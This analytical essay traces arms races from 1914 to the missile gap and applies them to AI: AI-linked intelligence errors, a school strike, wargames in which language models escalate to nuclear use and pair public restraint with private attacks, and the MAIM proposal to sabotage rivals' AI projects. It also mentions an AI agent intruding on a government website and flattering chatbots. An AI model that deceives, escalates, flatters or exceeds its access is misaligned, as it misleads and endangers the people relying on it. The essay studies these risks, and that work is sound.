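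The lock-in to the naval race was therefore incomplete, but Germany was much more firmly committed to military competition as a whole. Nobody in Berlin had to argue for spending less on weapons, because the army was a powerful rival for the same money. The army also got its own league in 1912, which grew to 360,000 affiliated members.

By 1913 Britain's lead in the naval race was secure and its relations with Germany had improved considerably, according to the Churchill Archives Centre, but both countries kept building warships until the war and beyond.

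### The land arms race and July 1914

After losing to Japan in 1905, Russia was too weak to threaten Germany or Austria-Hungary, but it recovered quickly. In 1910 it reorganised its army so that it could call up reservists and bring units to wartime strength faster. In 1913 it agreed with France to build railways that by 1917 or 1918 would carry its troops to the frontier up to 30 per cent faster. In July 1914 the Russian parliament approved a further programme to enlarge the peacetime army by 45 per cent, to nearly 1.9 million men, by 1917.

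These changes threatened the German war plan, which depended on Russia mobilising slowly. Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time, so its general staff intended to send most of the army through Belgium, defeat France within weeks and then move the troops east by rail before Russia was ready. Each day Russia saved in mobilising gave Germany one day less to defeat France. Under this plan, Germany could also hardly respond to a Russian mobilisation by mobilising and then waiting.

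On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary, with German support, declared war on Serbia a month later, and Russia mobilised to protect Serbia. Germany then declared war on Russia and France, and Britain entered the war on 4 August, after German troops invaded Belgium.

Weeks before the assassination, the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, said of a war, "We are ready—the sooner, the better for us." After the war, the former chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, admitted that it had been a preventive war "in a way", because the generals had told him Germany could still avoid defeat in 1914 but not two years later. France and Russia, meanwhile, felt strong enough to take a risk they would have refused five years earlier. The shift in the military balance toward France and Russia made Germany hurry and made its opponents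 less willing to back down.

Historians disagree about how much this explains. A. J. P. Taylor argued that railway timetables pushed governments into a war they did not want. That is hard to accept in full, because Germany promised early in July to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, before any great power had begun to mobilise. Annika Mombauer puts more weight on Moltke and other leaders who wanted to fight while they could still win. Stevenson considers the arms race and the shifting balance necessary for the war but not sufficient. He doubts that Germany enlarged its army to start a war, and notes that in the spring of 1914 its leaders were still considering more railways, fortresses and conscripts to keep their advantage.

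An earlier case supports him. In 1887 the German general staff also feared that Germany was losing its advantage, and its chief, Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, recommended attacking Russia. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck refused, the emperor backed him, and the arms race of those years ended in a fairly stable balance. France's strong fortresses helped, because German generals no longer expected a quick victory there.

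The naval race mattered more to how the war spread than to how it began. Bönker says it did not cause the decision for war in 1914, though it left distrust that made diplomacy harder. Brose gives it more weight, arguing that British ministers feared a victorious Germany would become too strong at sea to resist if Britain stayed out. Britain also seized two dreadnoughts that its shipyards had built for Turkey, which angered Turkish leaders and helped push them towards Germany. Brose's argument explains British and Turkish decisions well, but the naval race had little to do with the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Russia over Serbia.

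### How often arms races precede wars

Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, said the arms race had made war "inevitable". History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* counters this view with the example of the 1930s, when Britain, France and the United States failed to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan. Political scientists have tried to avoid relying on single examples by counting cases.

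Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 disputes between major powers. He multiplied the rates at which the two sides had been increasing their military strength, and classified a dispute as involving an arms race if the product was high. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes with an arms race (82 per cent) and in 3 of the 71 without one (4 per cent).

Critics objected to how Wallace had coded the cases. Multiplying the two sides' growth rates can make a one-sided build-up look like a race. The result is 100 if both sides grow by 10 per cent, but also if one grows by 50 per cent and the other by 2. Wallace also counted pairs of countries in the world wars separately, so the 1914 crisis, which set Germany against Russia, France and Britain, could supply several apparent confirmations.

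In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Diehl (1983) tried to repeat Wallace's result with different coding. War followed 3 of 13 disputes with an arms race (23 per cent) and 9 of 73 without one (12 per cent). With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Susan Sample later tested several of the rival measures on several lists of disputes. In a test that used Diehl's measure, war followed 14 of 53 disputes with an arms race (26 per cent) and 17 of 204 without one (8 per cent). The link remained when she used other measures or left out the disputes from the world wars. Her figures are the best guide to the size of the effect. War was about three times as common in disputes with an arms race, but nearly three quarters of those disputes ended without war. Because the studies count disputes, they leave out arms races without a serious confrontation and cannot show what share of all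 arms races end in war.

The link between arms races and war may also exist because hostility causes both arming and fighting. Suppose bitter enemies have 100 disputes and go to war in 30 per cent of them, while milder rivals have 100 disputes and go to war in 5 per cent, whether or not they have been arming. If 80 of the first group's disputes and 20 of the second's follow an arms race, those 100 disputes lead to 24 + 1 = 25 wars, and the other 100 lead to 6 + 4 = 10. Arms races then seem to make war two and a half times as likely, although they have no effect in this example.

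This is why, in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) answered Sample by asking for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. They also wanted more studies that follow states over time. In *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik*, Sample (1998) defends a causal link. She argues that leaders who believe in power politics see disputes differently when both sides are arming, and make choices that bring war closer.

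The years before 1914 suggest that arming and hostility can increase each other. After the crises over Morocco and the Balkans, governments enlarged their armies, which changed what they were willing to risk in the next crisis. Even with better data, it is hard to separate the effect of arming on hostility from the effect of hostility on arming by statistically comparing armed and unarmed disputes.

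### Races against opponents who were not racing

The British scare of 1909 exaggerated a real competition, while a later American scare was about a Soviet lead that did not exist. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, and in 1958 American intelligence judged that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962. Democratic politicians, including John F. Kennedy, attacked the Eisenhower administration for allowing a "missile gap". In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers.

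Although the United States was ahead, the Kennedy administration expanded its missile programmes, and the country eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for Soviet weakness in long-range ones. The resulting crisis brought the two states close to nuclear war.

Fear of a German atomic bomb was better founded. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, and the United States began the Manhattan Project in 1942. That year German officials decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war and kept their nuclear research small.

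Late in 1944 an American intelligence mission found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once he learned this, but nearly everyone else stayed on a project that by then employed more than 100,000 people. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August.

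Roosevelt's decision to start was reasonable given what he knew, and by 1944 his government also had a war with Japan to win. But neither American programme ended when the fear behind it proved false. Better intelligence can prevent a mistaken race if it arrives early, but it has much less effect after a government has built the factories and found other uses for the weapon.

### What writers on AI take from these races

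Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence could lead to war between great powers. They start from the claim that arms races can cause conflict, citing work by Gibler, Rider and Hutchison. Sample's results support the weaker claim that war is more common after both sides have armed, but do not show how much of the difference the arming caused.

Katzke and Futerman's main argument relies less on statistics. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they expect a state that is falling behind to act before its rival gains a decisive advantage. Germany's fear of Russia in 1914 partly fits that account. The naval race does not, because Britain did not attack the growing German fleet, and Germany moved money to its army when it fell behind at sea. But neither navy expected the other's next ship to decide the contest permanently, so their restraint is only weak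 evidence of how states would act if they believed superintelligence would do so.

Katzke and Futerman also say that the advantage would have to come suddenly, since rivals could otherwise keep pace. HMS Dreadnought was a sudden improvement, yet Germany had comparable ships in service about three years later. A rival might match new software sooner than that, or might never catch up if the leading system could rapidly improve itself.

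The proposed remedy is an agreement that each side can verify, which assumes that states would prefer joint restraint to racing. Verification helps when states want the same agreement but distrust each other. Inspections of shipyards and gun works might well have calmed the British in 1909. They would not have rescued the talks of 1912, because the two governments disagreed about British neutrality and about whether Britain should keep its naval superiority.

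Kempkey and colleagues expect smaller wars to speed up military competition in AI by showing great powers which weapons work. The Balkan War of 1912 did accelerate the land arms race, though mainly by changing the regional balance of power. Germany passed a law to enlarge its army in 1913, and France responded by extending military service from two years to three. Like Jervis, Kempkey and colleagues think it matters whether weapons favour attack or defence. In 1914 the French, German and Russian armies all planned to attack immediately, but machine guns and modern artillery gave the defenders an advantage. Leaders' beliefs about an untested weapon may therefore affect their decision to go to war more than its actual capabilities do.

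## AI advice in military crises

Governments judge their rivals largely from intelligence reports, and the American military now prepares some of those reports with AI. In the spring of 2026, a false report prepared with AI nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, as CNN's Lillis and Cohen revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (18 September 2026). In a crisis, the danger that officials will act on AI advice they have no time to check, or no longer know how to check, is more immediate than the danger that a machine will take over their decisions.

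### The Chinese ship

During the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to format this finding as a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. Aircraft were already in the air for an operation against the ship when officials looked more closely, discovered the mistake and called the operation off.

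The analyst had the first chance to catch the error, by comparing the chatbot's answer with the manifest or asking an expert on nuclear materials. According to TechRadar's *It almost started a war*, it is unclear whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had misinterpreted the cargo.

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence report. This made the error harder to notice. Officers trust such reports partly because, until recently, someone had to work through the evidence to write one.

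The report then circulated without anyone stopping it. Ynet reports that different parts of the military use different AI tools and safety procedures, and that officials told CNN no single set of rules governs how to verify AI-generated information before acting on it. Veteran intelligence officials also said that AI puts analysts under more pressure to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it too readily.

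Officials caught the false report only at the last check, when they went back to the underlying intelligence shortly before the operation. It is unclear from public accounts why they did so. If the military reviews the evidence before every armed boarding, it has a working safeguard, though a dangerously late one. But if somebody just happened to be suspicious, the next false report may get through.

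Even a very accurate chatbot would produce false alarms of this kind, because ships carrying nuclear components are so rare. Suppose analysts ask it about 1,000 ships, one of which carries such components. If it recognises 99 per cent of dangerous cargoes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, it will flag about eleven ships, ten of them harmless. A second, independent check of the same quality would clear nearly all of those ten, and a ship that both checks flagged would be dangerous about 91 per cent of the time. But the analyst's second use of AI only changed the format, so it gave readers no more reason to believe the finding.

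CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources, only two of whom said that armed personnel were preparing to board. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used, and the ship's name and the exact date are not public, according to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* (2026). The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Pentagon appears not to have replied publicly since.

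Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate failures of US military AI, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. They argued that no AI-generated errors should remain in intelligence that might lead to an attack on a nuclear-armed opponent.

One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", and Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, thinks the incident could have led to human extinction. Both outcomes would have required several further steps, starting with a Chinese decision to respond with force. In 1993 American intelligence, without using AI, wrongly concluded that the Chinese ship Yinhe was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed the ship for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found no such ingredients.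 China protested bitterly, but there was no fighting.

A sudden armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than a search after weeks of diplomacy. The United States also stops many ships in the region, so it has many chances to make such a mistake. It resumed its naval blockade of Iran in mid-July and by late November had turned back 158 commercial ships and disabled six others, according to Inquisitr's *U.S. aircraft disables propulsion of commercial ship after Iran blockade breach attempt* (2026).

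### The school in Minab

A worse error had occurred on 28 February, the first day of the war, when two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Hegseth had ordered the military to stop using Anthropic's models the day before. The attack killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but a wall had separated the two for about a decade, and the school had its own website.

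The military was choosing targets unusually fast. Its Maven system, which then contained Claude, combined satellite images, drone footage and intercepts, ranked possible targets, recommended weapons and drafted legal justifications, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier conflicts, staff could take hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but Maven helped cut much of that work to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

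Suppose a careful check of one target takes three hours of staff time. Checking 1,000 targets would take 3,000 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 375 people. At three minutes per target, seven people could get through the same list in one shift. The military could use the time saved to check each target more thoroughly or to attack more targets. In February, under orders for an overwhelming air assault, it attacked more targets.

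Accounts differ on what went wrong. In one, the fault lay mainly with old databases. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected its entry. Former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame.

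Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir, which makes Maven, responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. CNN reported that commanders had disregarded a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date.

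The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that nothing published so far shows that AI chose the school on its own. The false entry was years older than the war, and the school would still have been listed as a military site without AI. But the military could hardly have prepared so many targets so quickly without Maven, and some staff were counting on a check that the software did not perform. CNN's claim is harder to reconcile with the rest, unless the warning was about old intelligence in general rather than this building.

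In Pentagon data from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures have little bearing on this case because they measure how well it recognises things such as vehicles in images, whereas the school was a fixed building with the wrong label.

Slower work would not necessarily have saved the school either, since earlier reviews had missed the mistake. Specialists in protecting civilians might have caught it, because their job is to ask who uses a building, but the Pentagon had cut their numbers severely and none of them reviewed the site. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the programme that produced Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the investigators' report until after the midterm elections at the earliest,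 so these explanations still come mainly from unnamed officials.

The same kind of error could harm a nuclear power. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, partly because military databases still showed the embassy at an old address. Many Chinese people never believed it was an accident. AI could make such mistakes more likely, even without inventing anything, if it helps a military attack many more targets using the same old data.

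### Nuclear crises played by AI models

Researchers have also tested what AI models do when they make the decisions themselves. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in a crisis. One superpower had better technology, while the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader willing to take risks.

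Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The stakes differed across seven scenarios. In some, a country that backed down might lose its allies. In others, the two sides competed for resources, feared a first strike or faced the fall of their regime.

In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and action did not have to match, so a model could promise restraint while preparing an attack. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options described in words, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told that the change was an accident.

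King's College London, where Payne works, reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, the crisis reached threats of strategic nuclear attack, the kind that could destroy a country. Such attacks happened, but Payne calls them rare. No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even when it was losing badly. At most, models reduced the level of violence. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply.

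Deadlines changed who won the 21 games, 12 of which had one. Against the other two models, Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of eight with one. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as apparently passive when it had unlimited time, but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it would otherwise lose at the deadline.

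The sample is small, so chance could explain the result, though this is unlikely. If deadlines had made no difference, all six of GPT-5.2's wins would have fallen in its eight deadline games only about 3 per cent of the time. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so something else about those scenarios may have changed the models' behaviour. Still, the pattern resembles July 1914, when German generals who thought their position would weaken with time pressed for war.

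Real incidents have resembled the simulated accidents. If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship, Beijing would have seen an armed attack and could not have known that a chatbot had caused it. An AI agent can also do something that looks hostile without any government ordering it. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website.

Earlier experiments with weaker models had broadly similar results. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), each of five models ran eight imaginary countries for two simulated weeks. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes from a peaceful start, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

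Of the three experiments, only *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) has a human comparison group. Teams drawn from 214 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models simulated the same teams. The models could be more aggressive than the experts and responded strongly to changes in the scenario. They also behaved much the same whether the instructions described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, so they were poor stand-ins for particular people. But the models and experts agreed on many of the broad choices, a finding that Payne's short summary of the study leaves out.

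### What role-play shows about real advice

Payne's game probably exaggerates how readily these models would recommend nuclear war. Every match had a winner, and 86 per cent ended in a knockout, so a model playing to win had little reason to settle for a draw. The game's accidents only made moves more aggressive. Nobody would have died, so a model that recognized the scenario as a game would have been right to take risks that it might advise a real president against.

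People usually play wargames differently from the models. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied American wargames from the Cold War and found that the participating officials and officers were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even though they knew nobody would die. The unreality of a game therefore cannot fully explain the models' behavior. Some of it may come from their training, since strategists and novelists have written far more about nuclear crises that escalate than about quiet compromises.

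The models also played leaders, whereas a real adviser answers questions and leaves the decision to a person. The adviser's effect on the risk of war depends on how much its advice changes that decision. A better experiment would give the same briefing to several groups of experienced officials, let some of the groups consult an AI model, and compare what they decide. If the groups with AI escalated no more often than the others, an aggressive model in a game would be much less worrying.

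Wharton researchers found that ordinary users of language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on the model's judgement even when they know it is wrong, according to Defense One (2026). A Princeton paper found that chatbots' flattery makes people overconfident in what they already believe. Most intelligence officers have more training in doubting a source than these users, but the case of the Chinese ship suggests that such training does not always help.

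Leaders may also get AI advice directly, without going through their staff. In December 2025, President Trump reportedly spent hours with the chatbot Grok and asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. Two Democratic members of Congress have asked the White House about this, according to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. An intelligence agency would normally explain how confident it is in such a forecast and who disagrees. A leader using a chatbot alone has to ask for that information, and may keep repeating the question until the chatbot gives an answer they like.

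Payne's results also suggest that experience with one model may not help commanders judge when to distrust another, which is a risk even if the models are not too aggressive on average. The three models behaved differently under the same rules, and the same model behaved differently under time pressure. During the Iran war, the Pentagon replaced Claude with other companies' models, mostly because of a quarrel over contract terms. Commanders who had learned over months when to distrust one model would have had to learn it again for another in the middle of the war.

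### How AI advice could prevent mistakes

People also misread good information. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them to attack, although the ship's computer system correctly showed it climbing. A program that clearly alerted the captain when the crew's reports contradicted the data might have saved those lives.

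AI can do such checks in large numbers. After the Minab attack, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the functions said they had already found some inconsistencies. Comparing the target list with public maps could also have revealed the school. This didn't require better AI, since both the maps and the school's website were available before the war.

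Good advice could also make governments less confident of winning. Fearon argued that two well-informed states should usually be able to find a deal they both prefer to war. Suppose again that war would cost each side a fifth of what is at stake. If each government thinks it has a 75 per cent chance of winning, each will demand at least 55 per cent of the stakes, and no split can satisfy both. If better advice reduced both estimates to 60 per cent, each would accept 40 per cent, so many deals would be possible. With these costs, a deal exists if the two estimates add up to no more than 140 per cent.

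But the flattery that the Princeton researchers describe would push the estimates from 60 per cent back towards 75. An adviser that tells two presidents what they want to hear could make war more likely even if it gets every fact right. No adviser can assess what a rival has successfully hidden, so an AI model with the evidence Russia had in 1904 might also have underestimated Japan.

Opponents can also feed an AI system false evidence. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said that AI-enabled analysis allows missions that would once have been impossible. But he said that simple AI tools also help hostile groups undermine leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, 2026). In a crisis, a government might believe a forged video of an attack. It might also dismiss a genuine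 video of its rival's troops withdrawing and miss a chance to de-escalate.

Whether AI advice makes crises safer depends mainly on what governments do with the time it saves. Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports that officials at Special Operations Command said AI could give troops more time to focus, while a Pentagon official wanted it to find targets and speed up attacks on them. If AI cuts an analysis from eight hours to two, a government can spend the six hours it saves checking the analysis, or it can act six hours sooner.

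Rivalry encourages governments to act sooner. A government that expects its opponent to need eight hours has time for six hours of checks. If it thinks the opponent has the same AI and will act after two, every hour of checking may seem to give the enemy an advantage. Both governments might prefer a slower crisis, but neither can safely slow down alone. In the case of the ship, however, the United States was under no such pressure, because a cargo ship takes days to cross an ocean. Officials could have asked for the evidence at the start.

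More than 1.3 million American military and civilian staff had used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform within five months, according to figures cited by TechRadar. Use on this scale makes it increasingly impractical to keep AI out of intelligence work. A rule could require every report to show which findings came from AI, and require someone to confirm those findings from the original evidence before any use of force. This would take little effort and would probably have stopped the report on the Chinese ship.

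### Nuclear weapons and human control

The Soviet Union automated nuclear retaliation further than any other country is known to have done. In the mid-1980s it began operating Perimeter, a system meant to strike back even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Once the leaders activated it in a crisis, it would use sensors to look for nuclear explosions and test whether it could still reach the high command. If it detected explosions and got no answer, it would give launch authority to officers in a deep bunker, who could fire rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that the system still existed.

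Perimeter left the last step to people. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, argued that the system made a mistaken launch less likely because leaders who received a doubtful warning could wait, knowing that their country would retaliate even if the warning was true and they died.

A fully automatic system might also be a better deterrent. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that threats of automated retaliation may be more credible because humans have less control over them. With such a system, an enemy could not hope that a president would hesitate to kill millions of people in revenge.

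The same lack of control makes any malfunction much worse. If an automatic system had one chance in a thousand each year of firing by mistake, the chance over 50 years would be about 5 per cent. If two rivals each had such a system, the chance that at least one would fire by mistake in that time would be nearly 10 per cent. Nobody knows the annual risk for such a system, and testing could hardly measure it, because the system would have to work correctly in a war unlike any before it.

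In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made similar commitments. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out such decisions.

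These promises are hard to verify because an inspector could not tell from outside how much of a command system runs without people. The Trump administration has revoked National Security Memorandum 25, a Biden-era directive on military and intelligence uses of AI, and the three senators criticised the revocation. A framework written under that memorandum had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove people from nuclear decisions. The law Congress passed in 2024 did not depend on the memorandum, but it states a policy and sets no penalties.

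Human control alone would not have prevented the mistake over the Chinese ship, because a person asked the chatbot, a person sent out the report and people prepared the boarding. The agreement between Biden and Xi covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a leader could keep full control of that decision and still rely on an AI system's judgement that missiles were coming. The 2022 American commitment is better in this respect because it also covers the information a president receives.

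Leaders have the least time to decide when they are warned of a missile attack. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and once officers have confirmed the warning and briefed the president, ten minutes or less may be left for the decision. That is too little time for officials to go back to the original evidence, as they did with the ship.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. He could do this because he knew the system was new and understood what it had detected. An AI system that combined satellite images, radar and intercepted messages into a single assessment might give fewer false alarms, but an officer would have less information for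 judging whether an alarm was false. Governments that adopt such systems should therefore keep at least one source of warning that does not depend on AI, and officers who can interpret it.

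## The proposal to deter AI dominance by threatening sabotage

A government that fears a rival's AI might sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states openly threaten to do this, so that no state tries to win the AI race outright. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war and expect to survive it. Critics doubt that the threat would work, and some think it would make war more likely.

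### How the threat would work

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for thousands of AI systems designing their own successors with hardly any human researchers involved. An American company preparing to start one would alarm Chinese officials. If the company kept control of the result, the United States might gain a decisive strategic advantage, and if it lost control, the AI might threaten everyone. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that even American allies would fear a loss of control.

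Under MAIM, Chinese officials would say in advance what they could not accept. If the company went ahead, China would climb an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps that gives the other side chances to back down. Hackers might secretly corrupt the training run, then openly attack the data centre's computers. Missile strikes would come next, and attacks on targets unrelated to AI would come last. American officials who expected this might stop the recursion, or let inspectors check what the data centre was doing. The United States would threaten Chinese projects in the same way.

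Waiting is more dangerous under MAIM than under nuclear deterrence, because MAIM relies on acting first rather than on retaliating. A president whose submarines can survive a nuclear attack can take a day to decide whether to fire back. But if the president waits a day too long to sabotage a rival's recursively self-improving AI, that AI may already be able to prevent the sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence, because governments would be tempted to attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Clear warnings, inspections and gradual escalation would at least make them less hasty. They hope the arrangement would last for some years, until states could agree on something more stable. This defence is fair if the threat is credible, which depends on whether a rival could see a recursion coming, stop it and avoid a war.

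### Detecting progress and agreeing on a limit

A satellite can find a large data centre, but it cannot show whether the AI systems inside are answering customers' questions or designing their successors. American companies have stronger models than the ones they have released, so the released models are a poor guide to their progress. In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), David Abecassis points out that even developers often fail to predict what a new model will be able to do. They can also add to its abilities after training, so a foreign spy who read all their test results might still underestimate it.

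Recursion is also likely to arrive gradually. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already have begun, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. Suppose AI does 50 per cent of a company's research without human help this year, 60 per cent next year and 70 per cent the year after. A government that tolerated 50 per cent would struggle to justify an attack at 60, or at 70 after tolerating 60. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrast this gradual change with a nuclear attack, which nobody could mistake for an ordinary business decision.

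Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need an exact limit. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid failed, so a rival knows roughly which actions to avoid. In contrast, a company that gradually hands its research over to AI may not know that it is approaching China's limit, and Chinese officials may not know when the company has passed it.

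In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) worried most about this uncertainty. Each side would study the other's AI programme with near paranoia, which could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

How much time a rival would have is also in dispute. Abecassis thinks a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say it would take months or years in most projections. Even a slow recursion could make a small lead matter much more. If research sped up tenfold, a country that started three months before its rival would, by the time the rival started, have made as much progress as used to take two and a half years.

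Inspections would help with all of this, but governments would first have to agree to them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to pressure them into agreeing. Abecassis objects that this argument is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, and needs a credible threat to get inspections. The state could avoid this problem by threatening targets that are easier to find, such as ordinary data centres, but this would look much more like blackmail.

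Abecassis would rather set the limit earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the gathering of large numbers of them in data centres. Inspectors can count chips, so a violation would be easier to prove. A major drawback is that such a limit would also hold back medical research, translation and everything else that uses the same chips.

### How much damage would be enough

Sabotage may only delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to the last good one. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached, according to Abecassis. AI chips are harder to reach with one attack because different companies run them in different buildings. An operator who notices something wrong can also switch off the power. In the war games Abecassis has seen, sabotage slowed both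 the American and the Chinese projects but never stopped either.

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are more fragile than this. The largest data centres are hard to hide underground because of their size and heat, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of chips for months or years. An attack on Taiwan's factories would be the most drastic way to do so.

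A delay might be enough, because MAIM is supposed to prevent one state from having superintelligence alone. Suppose the United States is three months ahead and sabotage halves the speed of its research. If China's research continues at full speed, China catches up in six months. But if the United States slows China's research by the same amount, the gap remains three months' worth of progress, which takes six months to cover at half speed. Mutual sabotage would give both governments more time to negotiate, but the leader would keep its advantage.

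Stealing a rival's AI might work better than sabotaging it. Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and a stolen copy narrows the gap without destroying anything. But theft would not reduce the danger of losing control of AI, since two states would then have the same unreliable system.

### Keeping sabotage from becoming war

Even a state that could stop a rival's project might not dare to. In 2018 the Trump administration declared that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If American officials believed this, they would treat the threat of sabotage as a bluff and continue their project.

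Secret sabotage is safer for the attacker, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that MAIM would work even if the victim never learned who was responsible. A company that expects somebody to ruin its training run has less reason to start one. But the early steps on the ladder are also supposed to be warnings. If engineers mistake a corrupted training run for a software fault, they won't be warned unless the attacker admits what it did and risks retaliation.

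Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the ladder would be useful even against a government determined to continue. That government would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and by refusing inspections it would reveal its hostile intentions. They are right about the money, but a refusal would reveal much less than they suppose, because few governments would want a rival's inspectors near their military and commercial secrets, whatever they planned to do with their AI.

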